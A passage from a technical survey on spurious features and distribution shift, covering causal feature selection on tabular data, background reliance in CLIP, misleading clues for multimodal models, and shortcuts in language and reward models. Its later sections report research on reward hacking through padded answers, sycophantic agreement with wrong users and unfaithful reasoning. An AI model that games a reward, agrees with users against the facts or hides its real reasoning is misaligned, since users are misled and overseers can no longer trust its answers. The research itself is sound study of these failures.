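- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label, and it is hard to argue that they influence it.

For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The sizes of the sets varied a great deal:

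| Task | What defines the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Preferred race category | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Correct answers in an online learning tool (ASSISTments) | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | None |
| Death in hospital | Insurance type | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

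Nastl and Hardt trained many types of models on each feature set, including XGBoost and other boosting methods, which build decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They also trained several neural networks, Group DRO, the domain adversary and methods that align the domains' representations. They tuned each method with 50 trials, using training-domain validation, and trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

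Allowing for margins of error, models trained on all features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both the training domains and the new ones, and models trained on the arguably causal features did better than those trained on the causal ones. Both results fit the threshold example, as long as the shifts were mild.

In Nastl and Hardt's data, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains for models with all features than for causal models on seven tasks. Causal models had a smaller drop only on the hospital mortality task, where they did so by predicting the majority label. A mild shift doesn't explain the causal models' larger drops, since the causal predictor in the two-cue example loses no accuracy however far the background shifts.

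Causal models essentially predicted the majority label on seven of the 16 tasks, which makes those results hard to interpret. If 90% of patients survive in one domain and 80% in another, a model that always predicts survival loses ten points of accuracy without using any features, so its drop is not evidence about whether causal relations are stable. The theorem also assumes that the table includes all the causes, and five features out of 7,491 are unlikely to be all the causes of death in hospital. The causal sets were designed to exclude features whose causal role was doubtful, so they were probably far from causally sufficient.

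### What anti-causal features added

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domains on all five tasks.

One possible explanation is that a feature changes accuracy only when it moves the predicted probability across 50%. Suppose that 12% of people have diabetes, and that high blood pressure triples the odds. The probability rises to 29%, so a model that uses only blood pressure still predicts "no diabetes" for everyone. If an independent risk factor triples the odds again, the probability reaches 55% and the prediction changes. A feature that doesn't improve accuracy by itself can therefore improve it in combination with others.

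Stable effects of the label can improve predictions in theory too, as in the regression example. This result counts against using only causes of the label, but not against using only features whose relation to the label is stable.

### Causal algorithms and robustness checks

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods meant to find stable or causal features automatically. They ran invariant risk minimization (IRM), REx, the AND-mask and two related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features, and their accuracy usually fell between that of those models and that of models trained on the causal features. The methods may have extracted something close to the causal or arguably causal features, or they may just have predicted poorly.

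Causal discovery algorithms rarely returned any causes. Invariant causal prediction did so on one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independence tests, did so on four of 14. It listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although this number is more plausibly an effect.

Because the researchers might have misclassified some features, they removed each causal feature in turn and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal sets. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. They trained another 468,000 models for these checks. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set in the new domains.

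The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. All the subsets that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill influences whether a student gets the answer right, so leaving out a cause improved accuracy. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this. One guess is that schools differ in which skills they teach well, so that a rounding question is easy at one school and hard at another. The skill would then be a cause whose effect changes between domains.

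Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would expect such changes. For example, smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all features might be best. If domains contain the same kinds of examples in different proportions, the most accurate classifier in one domain is the most accurate in all of them. This holds if the domains differ in how common each combination of features is but not in how often each combination has a given label, in which case no feature is spurious. Without that condition it can fail, because the shift in the two-cue example also changes only the proportions of four kinds of examples, yet it reverses the best answer.

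### Were the causal features stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that these experiments didn't meet the theory's assumptions. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. These included place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulty seeing for public health insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation to the label barely changed.

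Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were misclassified or that unmeasured variables influenced both the features and the label. A model with all features would then do better because it can use more of the stable features.

A cause can also look unstable when changes are measured one feature at a time, even if nothing about how Y arises has changed. Suppose Y = A + B plus noise, where A and B are causes with variance 1. If A and B are uncorrelated in one domain and have a correlation of 0.5 in another, the regression coefficient of Y on A alone changes from 1 to 1.5. A regression on both causes gives each a coefficient of 1 in both domains.

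Machlanski and colleagues also fault the study for including features without first checking that they were stable. An engineer could check stability only across the training domains, because checking it in the new domain would require labels that aren't available yet. If the engineer selects features by their measured stability, knowing which ones are causes may add little.

To show when causal features help, they simulated data from the equation

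y = a x + s (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of features that they call non-causal, and s controls the shift. They trained linear regressions with s = 1. With s = 1 in the test data too, the model with all features won, but with s = −1, the model with only x won.

The point where the advantage changes hands is easy to calculate if x and r are independent and r averages zero. Let B be the variance of b · r, and let the noise have variance 1. With unlimited training data, the expected squared errors are:

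all features: 1 + (1 − s)² B

only x: 1 + s² B

The two errors are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal model predicts better once the contribution of r falls below half its strength in training. At s = −1 with B = 1, the error is 5 with all features and 2 with x alone.

The simulation illustrates the theory, but r appears in the equation that generates y. The variables in such an equation are usually read as causes of y, so r is a cause too, though its effect changes. The experiment therefore shows that stable features can predict better than unstable ones, which is a weaker claim than saying that causes predict better than non-causes.

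### Hidden causes that change

In *When Shift Happens*, presented at ICLR 2026, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that influence both the features and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Because these policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps can differ too, even if income has the same effect everywhere.

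One of the paper's simulations makes this concrete. The hidden confounder is U, and X is a cause of Y:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

The average of U, written μ, is −2 and 2 in the two training domains and 0 and 4 in the test domains. If U and the noise terms all have variance 1 within a domain, the best prediction of Y from X is about

0.45 X − 1.83 μ

The causal effect of X on Y is always 1, but the best prediction from X changes with μ. For the same value of X, the best predictions in the two training domains differ by 7.3. A model that uses only X makes the same prediction in both domains, so it can't match both.

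Features that don't cause Y can help predict it by carrying information about U. The simulation includes up to 20 such proxies, each equal to 0.1U plus noise. Multiplying one proxy by ten gives an estimate of U whose error has a standard deviation of 10 (again assuming noise with variance 1), and averaging 20 such estimates reduces this to 2.2. Prediction error in the new domains fell as the number of proxies increased. Discarding non-causal features could therefore lower accuracy.

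Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight datasets and asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible confounders. This doesn't show that hidden confounding caused their results on real data, because such shifts can have other causes and GPT-4o's list shows only that confounders are plausible.

### Splitting up the predictive information

Reddy and colleagues also give a general account of what a predictor needs under distribution shift. Let Z be the representation, Ŷ the prediction and E the domain. They divide the mutual information between label and prediction into six terms:

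I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) − ½ I(Z; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(Z; E) − ½ I(Y; E | Z) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ)

| Term | Their name for it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z; Y \| E) | Conditional informativeness | How well the representation predicts the label within a domain |
| I(Z; E \| Y) | Variation | How much the representation differs between domains among examples with the same label |
| I(Y; E) | Label shift | How much the label frequencies differ |
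| I(Z; E) | Feature shift | How much the representation differs overall |
| I(Y; E \| Z) | Concept shift | How much the domain adds to a prediction from the representation |
| I(Z; Y \| Ŷ) | Residual | Information about the label that the final prediction loses |

The derivation is short. Because the prediction is computed from the representation, I(Y; Ŷ) equals I(Z; Y) minus the residual. The chain rule for mutual information then gives two expressions for I(Z; Y):

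I(Z; Y) = I(Z; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Z)

I(Z; Y) = I(Z; Y | E) + I(Z; E) − I(Z; E | Y)

Averaging the two and subtracting the residual gives the six terms.

Reddy and colleagues then claim that the four middle terms cancel when a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and the features are either all causes or all effects of the label. This would leave only conditional informativeness minus the residual. They conclude that a model should learn the relation that holds within each domain instead of looking for one that holds in all of them.

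The cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose U is 1 for 90% of the examples in one domain and 10% in another of equal size, and X and Y almost always equal U. Over both domains together, X provides close to 1 bit of information about Y. Within each domain, it provides only about 0.47 bits, because one label is already much more common. The shortened formula gives 0.47, and the missing 0.53 bits are in the terms that were supposed to cancel. The proof assumes that opening a path in the causal graph always increases dependence, but the graph shows only which variables can be dependent, not how strongly.

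The researchers' estimates of the four terms often nearly cancelled in the real datasets. However, their estimates of concept shift are around 2 bits for seven of the eight datasets, which cannot be right because a label with two values can carry at most 1 bit.

### Which features made the difference?

The accuracy figures don't depend on the decomposition. Reddy and colleagues used Nastl and Hardt's feature sets and averaged each method's accuracy over five random choices of settings. In the new domains, the averages over their datasets were:

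| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

All five methods did better with all features than with the causal ones alone. But for every method except IRM, nearly all the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features added 0.3 points for XGBoost and slightly lowered the accuracy of three other methods. This supports the suspicion that the strictly causal sets lacked important causes, though it isn't conclusive, because the arguably causal sets also include features that the label may influence.

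The low scores of IRM and REx don't show that stable relations are useless. When the researchers tuned three of the methods on five datasets, IRM averaged 65.5% accuracy in the new domains, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. On diabetes, IRM averaged only 42.5% even in the training domains, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points across five runs, while the ordinary network scored 87.7%. On three other datasets, all five IRM runs had the same accuracy to two decimal places, which is what would happen if the model always gave the same answer. IRM seems to have failed to learn the task, so its scores are weak evidence about the features.

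XGBoost's high scores have prompted a further claim about confounding. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper at the same conference, argues that boosting implicitly sorts the examples into stable environments and predicts well within each. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that boosting is flexible enough to fit patterns caused by hidden confounding, which can make it less robust when the confounding changes. It proposes slowing learning along the directions in which the features vary most, on the assumption that the confounding is concentrated there. Both accounts could be right on different data, since boosting can use proxies for a confounder only if the table contains some.

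Learning a separate relation for each domain also leaves a practical problem, because an engineer has to decide which relation to use in a domain without labels. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the prediction as an average over the possible values z of the confounder:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(z | X) × P(Y | X, z)

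Reddy and colleagues say their method trains one expert model for each value and assumes that every value in the new domain also occurred in training. This assumption could easily fail in the linear simulation, where the test average of 4 is above both training averages (−2 and 2).

Hidden confounding doesn't necessarily rule out methods based on invariance. In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) use ideas from econometrics to propose a stronger form of invariance for confounded data. They compare the resulting method with ordinary training on synthetic and real datasets.

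### What would test the causal hypothesis?

The replies mostly narrow the causal hypothesis. The theorem remains true, but it applies only when the table includes the relevant causes, their relation to the label is stable, and the other features shift far enough. On the tables that Nastl and Hardt studied, choosing features by expert knowledge of causes didn't improve accuracy in new domains, and neither reply gives a real dataset where it does. More generally, models that are more accurate in the training domain tend to be more accurate elsewhere, which also favours using every informative feature by default.

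An appeal to hidden causes can explain away almost any failure, since nobody can prove that a table includes every cause. A fair test would therefore have to establish several things before anyone compares the models:

- The measured causes predict the label clearly better than the majority label does.
- Some non-causal feature predicts it better still in training.
- Outside evidence, such as a controlled experiment, shows that the relation between the causes and the label is the same in every domain.
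- The non-causal feature becomes slightly less reliable in some new domains and much less reliable in others, so that researchers can see whether the causal model takes the lead at the expected threshold.

Colored MNIST has most of these properties, but only because its designers chose the frequencies. Nastl and Hardt suggest two candidates that are more realistic. One is predicting hospital deaths before and after the hospital changes its information system. New software can change how staff record a measurement without changing the patient's illness, so some features should become unreliable while their underlying causes stay the same.

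The other is to predict deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital. If a hospital treats its riskiest patients most intensively, a dangerous condition can look harmless in its records, and a model that learned this pattern would underestimate the danger for patients at home. But treatment also affects survival, so the table would have to include it. Otherwise the relation between the remaining causes and the label would also change between hospital and home, and the missing cause could again explain a failure of the causal model.

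## Do large pretrained models still depend on spurious features?

Large pretrained models still depend on spurious features, but the extent is harder to measure than in a small classifier. The Waterbirds dataset has a known spurious feature that matches the label at a known rate. Nobody has a comparable list of spurious features and their rates for a model trained on billions of captioned pictures or on much of the web. Researchers therefore have to find a suspicious correlation first. They often do this by searching for the model's mistakes, which can make the model look worse than it is.

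### The same animal on two backgrounds

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to give a picture and its own caption similar representations, and a picture and other captions dissimilar ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo", one for each possible label, and chooses the most similar. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples for the task.

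CLIP is much more robust than ImageNet-trained networks on many tests of distribution shift, but most of those tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal to find CLIP's own weaknesses:

1. Collect 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and remove the unclear ones.
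2. Label the background of each photo, such as snow, grass or water.
3. Measure one CLIP model's accuracy on each background, and keep the animals for which it varies by more than five points.
4. For each animal, put the background with the highest accuracy in the easy group and the one with the lowest in the hard group.

This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Wang and colleagues then tested other models on the same photos:

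| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
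| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Training on five times as much data from the same kind of source barely changed the drop, while a much larger network or stricter data filtering reduced it. The model used to choose the groups has the largest drop, as expected. With about 150 photos per group, chance alone often produces a difference of five points, so some animals may have been included by luck. Chance differences of that size are too small to explain drops of 20 points in other CLIP models.

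The ImageNet networks had smaller drops than comparable CLIP models, but this doesn't show that they rely less on backgrounds in general. The photos show backgrounds that mislead CLIP, and a search with an ImageNet network might have found different ones.

Wang and colleagues also prove that CLIP's training objective doesn't protect against spurious features. If captions about polar bears usually accompany pictures of snow, training a model to match pictures with their captions also teaches it to match snow with "polar bear". Their theorem covers linear networks with one core feature, one background feature and a nearly perfect correlation between background and label. For example, suppose the core feature averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the background averages ±2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With enough examples, the theorem guarantees at least 98% accuracy when the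 background matches the label and an error rate of at least 66% when it doesn't.

In one experiment, CLIP was fine-tuned on images of nine kinds of object, each of which appeared against its own background colour about 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's objective gave no meaningful gain in robustness over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the background colour.

### How much of the drop comes from the background?

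Photos with different backgrounds also differ in other ways. A flamingo in front of the sky is probably flying, so CLIP may fail to recognize its pose.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate these causes. Their method groups the patches of an image into regions, hides one region at a time from CLIP, and measures how much the similarity to the predicted label falls. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

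CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The proportions of background-driven errors were 6.23% and 7.26%. Whether these are proportions of all errors or of all photos, background-driven errors account for at most 1.4 points of the gap. In most of its errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This probably understates the influence of the background. Suppose a jaguar's coat and shape add 3.0 to the score for "jaguar" and 2.9 to the score for "cheetah", and dry grass adds 0.3 to "cheetah". The model then predicts "cheetah", by 3.2 to 3.0. About 90% of the "cheetah" score comes from the animal, so the method would attribute the error to the animal, even though the model would have predicted "jaguar" without the grass.

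Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) does this with OCCAM, a method that masks out everything except the object. For two large CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gaps between common and uncommon backgrounds stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without masking, so background reliance alone can't explain them.

Agarwal and colleagues also created a controlled test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original ImageNet pictures, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Because the same objects appear in every setting, COVAR provides better evidence than CounterAnimal that CLIP relies on backgrounds. However,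 the editing may also have altered the objects or left traces that lowered CLIP's accuracy.

### Questions with a misleading clue

Newer multimodal models answer questions about pictures instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations in these models by examining their wrong answers. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. GPT-4o itself classified 1,717 of these errors as caused by a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed on 194 of them. For example, the model answers that it is raining when a picture shows someone holding an umbrella on a sunny day.

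For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case if accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max, which left 124 correlations. A difference of three pictures in ten is weak evidence by itself. If a model's true accuracy were 70% with and without the feature, the case would still pass on that model by chance about 11% of the time, and on at least one of three such independent models about 30% of the time.

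The benchmark contains the original questions and the generated pictures with the misleading feature. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of which were o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models from April 2025:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
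| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scored low on the original questions because of how they were selected. But the other 14 models also scored below random guessing, so the same clues that misled GPT-4o led them to wrong answers too.

### Avoiding a feature or having data that break the correlation

A model can ignore the background either because it has learned to rely on the object whatever surrounds it, or because its training data showed the object in so many places that the background predicted little. The second kind of model has no protection against a new correlation. CLIP learned such a correlation when Wang and colleagues introduced one during fine-tuning.

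Studies suggest that the variety of CLIP's pretraining data explains much of the model's robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on sketches and paintings because it has seen nearly identical pictures. The study removed the training pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's pictures are. Performance didn't fall significantly, so close matches alone don't explain CLIP's results.

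*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted pictures from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions such as drawings, then trained CLIP on only one of these domains. CLIP's ability to generalize fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained networks.

The two results are compatible. CLIP's training data must include the test picture's domain, but needn't include a near copy of the picture itself. A collection that includes photographs, cartoons and sketches of giraffes breaks the correlation between "giraffe" and the colour of the coat. Sketches are not an unseen domain for a model trained on that collection, so a high score on the sketches in PACS doesn't show that the model would cope with an unseen domain.

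Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse comes closer to teaching a model to avoid spurious features in general. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on some of the correlations and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out original questions was 35.2% before fine-tuning, 45.6% after training on original questions and 78.4% after training on the generated pictures.

However, every picture in the last training set contains an obvious clue that points to a wrong answer. The model could have learned to distrust the obvious answer, a strategy that would also work on the held-out questions. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy fell because models need some of these shortcuts to perform as well as usual.

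### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

In language models, the form of a sentence can act as a spurious feature. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this under control, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as the country of a city or the genre of a book. Each kind of fact had its own sentence template, defined by parts of speech. They then tested each fact with its usual template and with the template of another subject, using several wordings. These are the shares of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models:

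| Wording | 1B, usual / other | 7B, usual / other | 13B, usual / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

Reversing the meaning with antonyms hardly changed accuracy, but changing the template cut it roughly in half. Accuracy was also low with random words, so the models did not use the parts of speech alone. A larger model did better on paraphrases of the usual template but little or no better on other templates.

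Using the template makes sense in this experiment because the sentences are deliberately vague. In a sentence like "X has a fundamental association with Y", the words don't indicate whether the expected answer is a country, a genre or an author, so the template may be the only clue.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on sentiment classification. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% with "in-domain" templates to 48% with other templates, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both. But a template counted as in-domain for a question if the model had answered correctly with the template's exact wording, so a model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would show a gap. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative, because they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the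 dataset the templates came from.

### Habits from separate training sets

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces similar failures to post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Post-training combines datasets that each teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting mistakes. If one dataset happens to use a particular style, the model may learn to produce that behaviour in response to the style. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

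Their search program, SURF, combines up to five attributes, such as "asks for a yes or no answer", into a prompt. A second model scores the response for a chosen failure, and attributes from high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. After the search, these shares of the 75 resulting prompts made the model contradict the user without reason:

| Model | Unwarranted contradictions |
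|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% |

The percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often these models, mostly from late 2025, fail in ordinary use. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, which suggests that the models respond to something more general than an exact phrase.

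Murray and colleagues could connect failures to particular correlations in the training data only for Tülu 3, because only its data is public. They supported the connection by removing data and retraining. The correlations came from supervised examples but persisted in the finished model, after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

### Correcting a finished language model

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's predictions, whereas refitting the last layer and ablating a concept both require access to its internals. A second model edits the text to change the shortcut's value, and the method averages the original model's predictions across the different versions.

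The earlier example with two cues shows the difficulty. Suppose the causal cue indicates "giraffe" and the background indicates "horse". The model gives "giraffe" a probability of 25%, and 96% after the background is changed. The causal cue alone deserves 75%, but a plain average gives 61%. The correct weights are 0.3 and 0.7, which are the shares of training examples in which the background disagreed and agreed with the causal cue:

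0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.96 ≈ 0.75

Matton and colleagues proved that the best predictor that ignores the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind, but that the trained model and unlabelled test data generally aren't enough to determine the weights. So they developed tests for choosing among several weightings. The resulting method requires someone to identify the shortcut first, but it performed almost as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

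### Long and agreeable answers

Spurious features in a reward model can spread to other models. A reward model gives each answer to a question a score s, and developers use the scores to train a language model. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another model, preferred one. The usual assumption is

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

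Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons because thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that detects only which answer is longer minimizes its loss by scoring that answer ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. This is reasonable for the training pairs, but a language model trained to increase its score can pad its answers, making them longer without making them more thorough. Training against the reward model thus causes the distribution shift that breaks the correlation between length and thoroughness.

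Agreement with the user can be a spurious feature in the same way. If users are usually right, good answers usually agree with them, so a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. The language model is then rewarded for agreeing with users even when they are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, cite earlier evidence that reward models favour length, certain formats and sycophancy. Their correction, Crome, doesn't require a list of such features:

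1. For a question and its two answers, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) names the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
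4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.
5. It trains the final reward model on the original and new pairs together.

The third step is necessary because a rewrite usually changes more than one thing. Removing the explanation from an answer about why the sky is blue makes it both less complete and shorter, so a model can still learn from the pair that longer is better. If the same two answers are paired with a question about boiling eggs, they are equally useless, so their difference in length should not affect the score.

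With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the losses are

preferred pair: −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's

tied pair: −½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 at Δ = 0 and 1.13 at Δ = 2. (The published formula puts an extra minus sign before this term, which would reward unequal scores, but the text makes the intention clear.)

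On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, versions based on Gemma-2-9B scored as follows. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs:

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

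Gemini's rewrites add information about what makes an answer good as well as removing correlations, so some of the gain may come from that information. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B, Crome's average fell to 85.2%, still above RRM's.

A more direct test of spurious features changes the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With the weaker rewriter, accuracy on these inputs was 60.0% for the ordinary model, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for Crome. Crome still scored 17 points lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21 points lower for the ordinary model. Crome's accuracy may still drop because the ties involve only irrelevant answers, so a network could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and keep rewarding it otherwise.

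### Do larger models or explicit reasoning help?

Larger CLIP models had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger CLIP models were also better at distinguishing real class members from pictures that contain only a spurious feature. Larger OLMo-2 models did no better than smaller ones when the template changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained no exceptions to the correlation.

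*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tests how well models work out what characters in a story believe. Training on a dataset that allowed shortcuts raised accuracy on similar questions but harmed generalization to others. This happened with both supervised training and reinforcement learning, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. On a dataset without shortcuts, increasing the model from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy from 83.0% to 89.1% when it learned to reason by reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that the larger model would resist shortcuts if its training data allowed them.

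Models can also take shortcuts in their written reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to find the remainder when (a − b) × c is divided by 38. The models were supposed to work out a − b first. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and if c is 19, the answer is 0 whenever a − b is even. The models skipped the a − b step more often on problems with such values of c.

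On SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues compared a direct question with two other prompts. One asked the model to reason step by step, and the other told it to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. Accuracy on the original questions was:

| Model | Direct question | Step by step | Warned about spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
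| Llama 3.2 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

The warning helped much more than reasoning alone, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most about two points. The models could therefore sometimes ignore a misleading clue when told to look for one, but they rarely did so without the warning. Even with the warning, they got about half of the questions wrong.

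Islam, Okuyama and Siauw (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied multimodal models that reason before answering. They asked questions about pictures while a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer, and checked whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed with the user. On medical pictures, after repeated pressure, the most affected model's reasoning agreed with the user 95.7% of the time. On the tasks that required the most reasoning, when the researchers put a model's own earlier correct reasoning back, it recovered 79.2% of the answers it had got wrong by agreeing with the user. In those cases, the user's claim had changed the reasoning, which led to the wrong answer.
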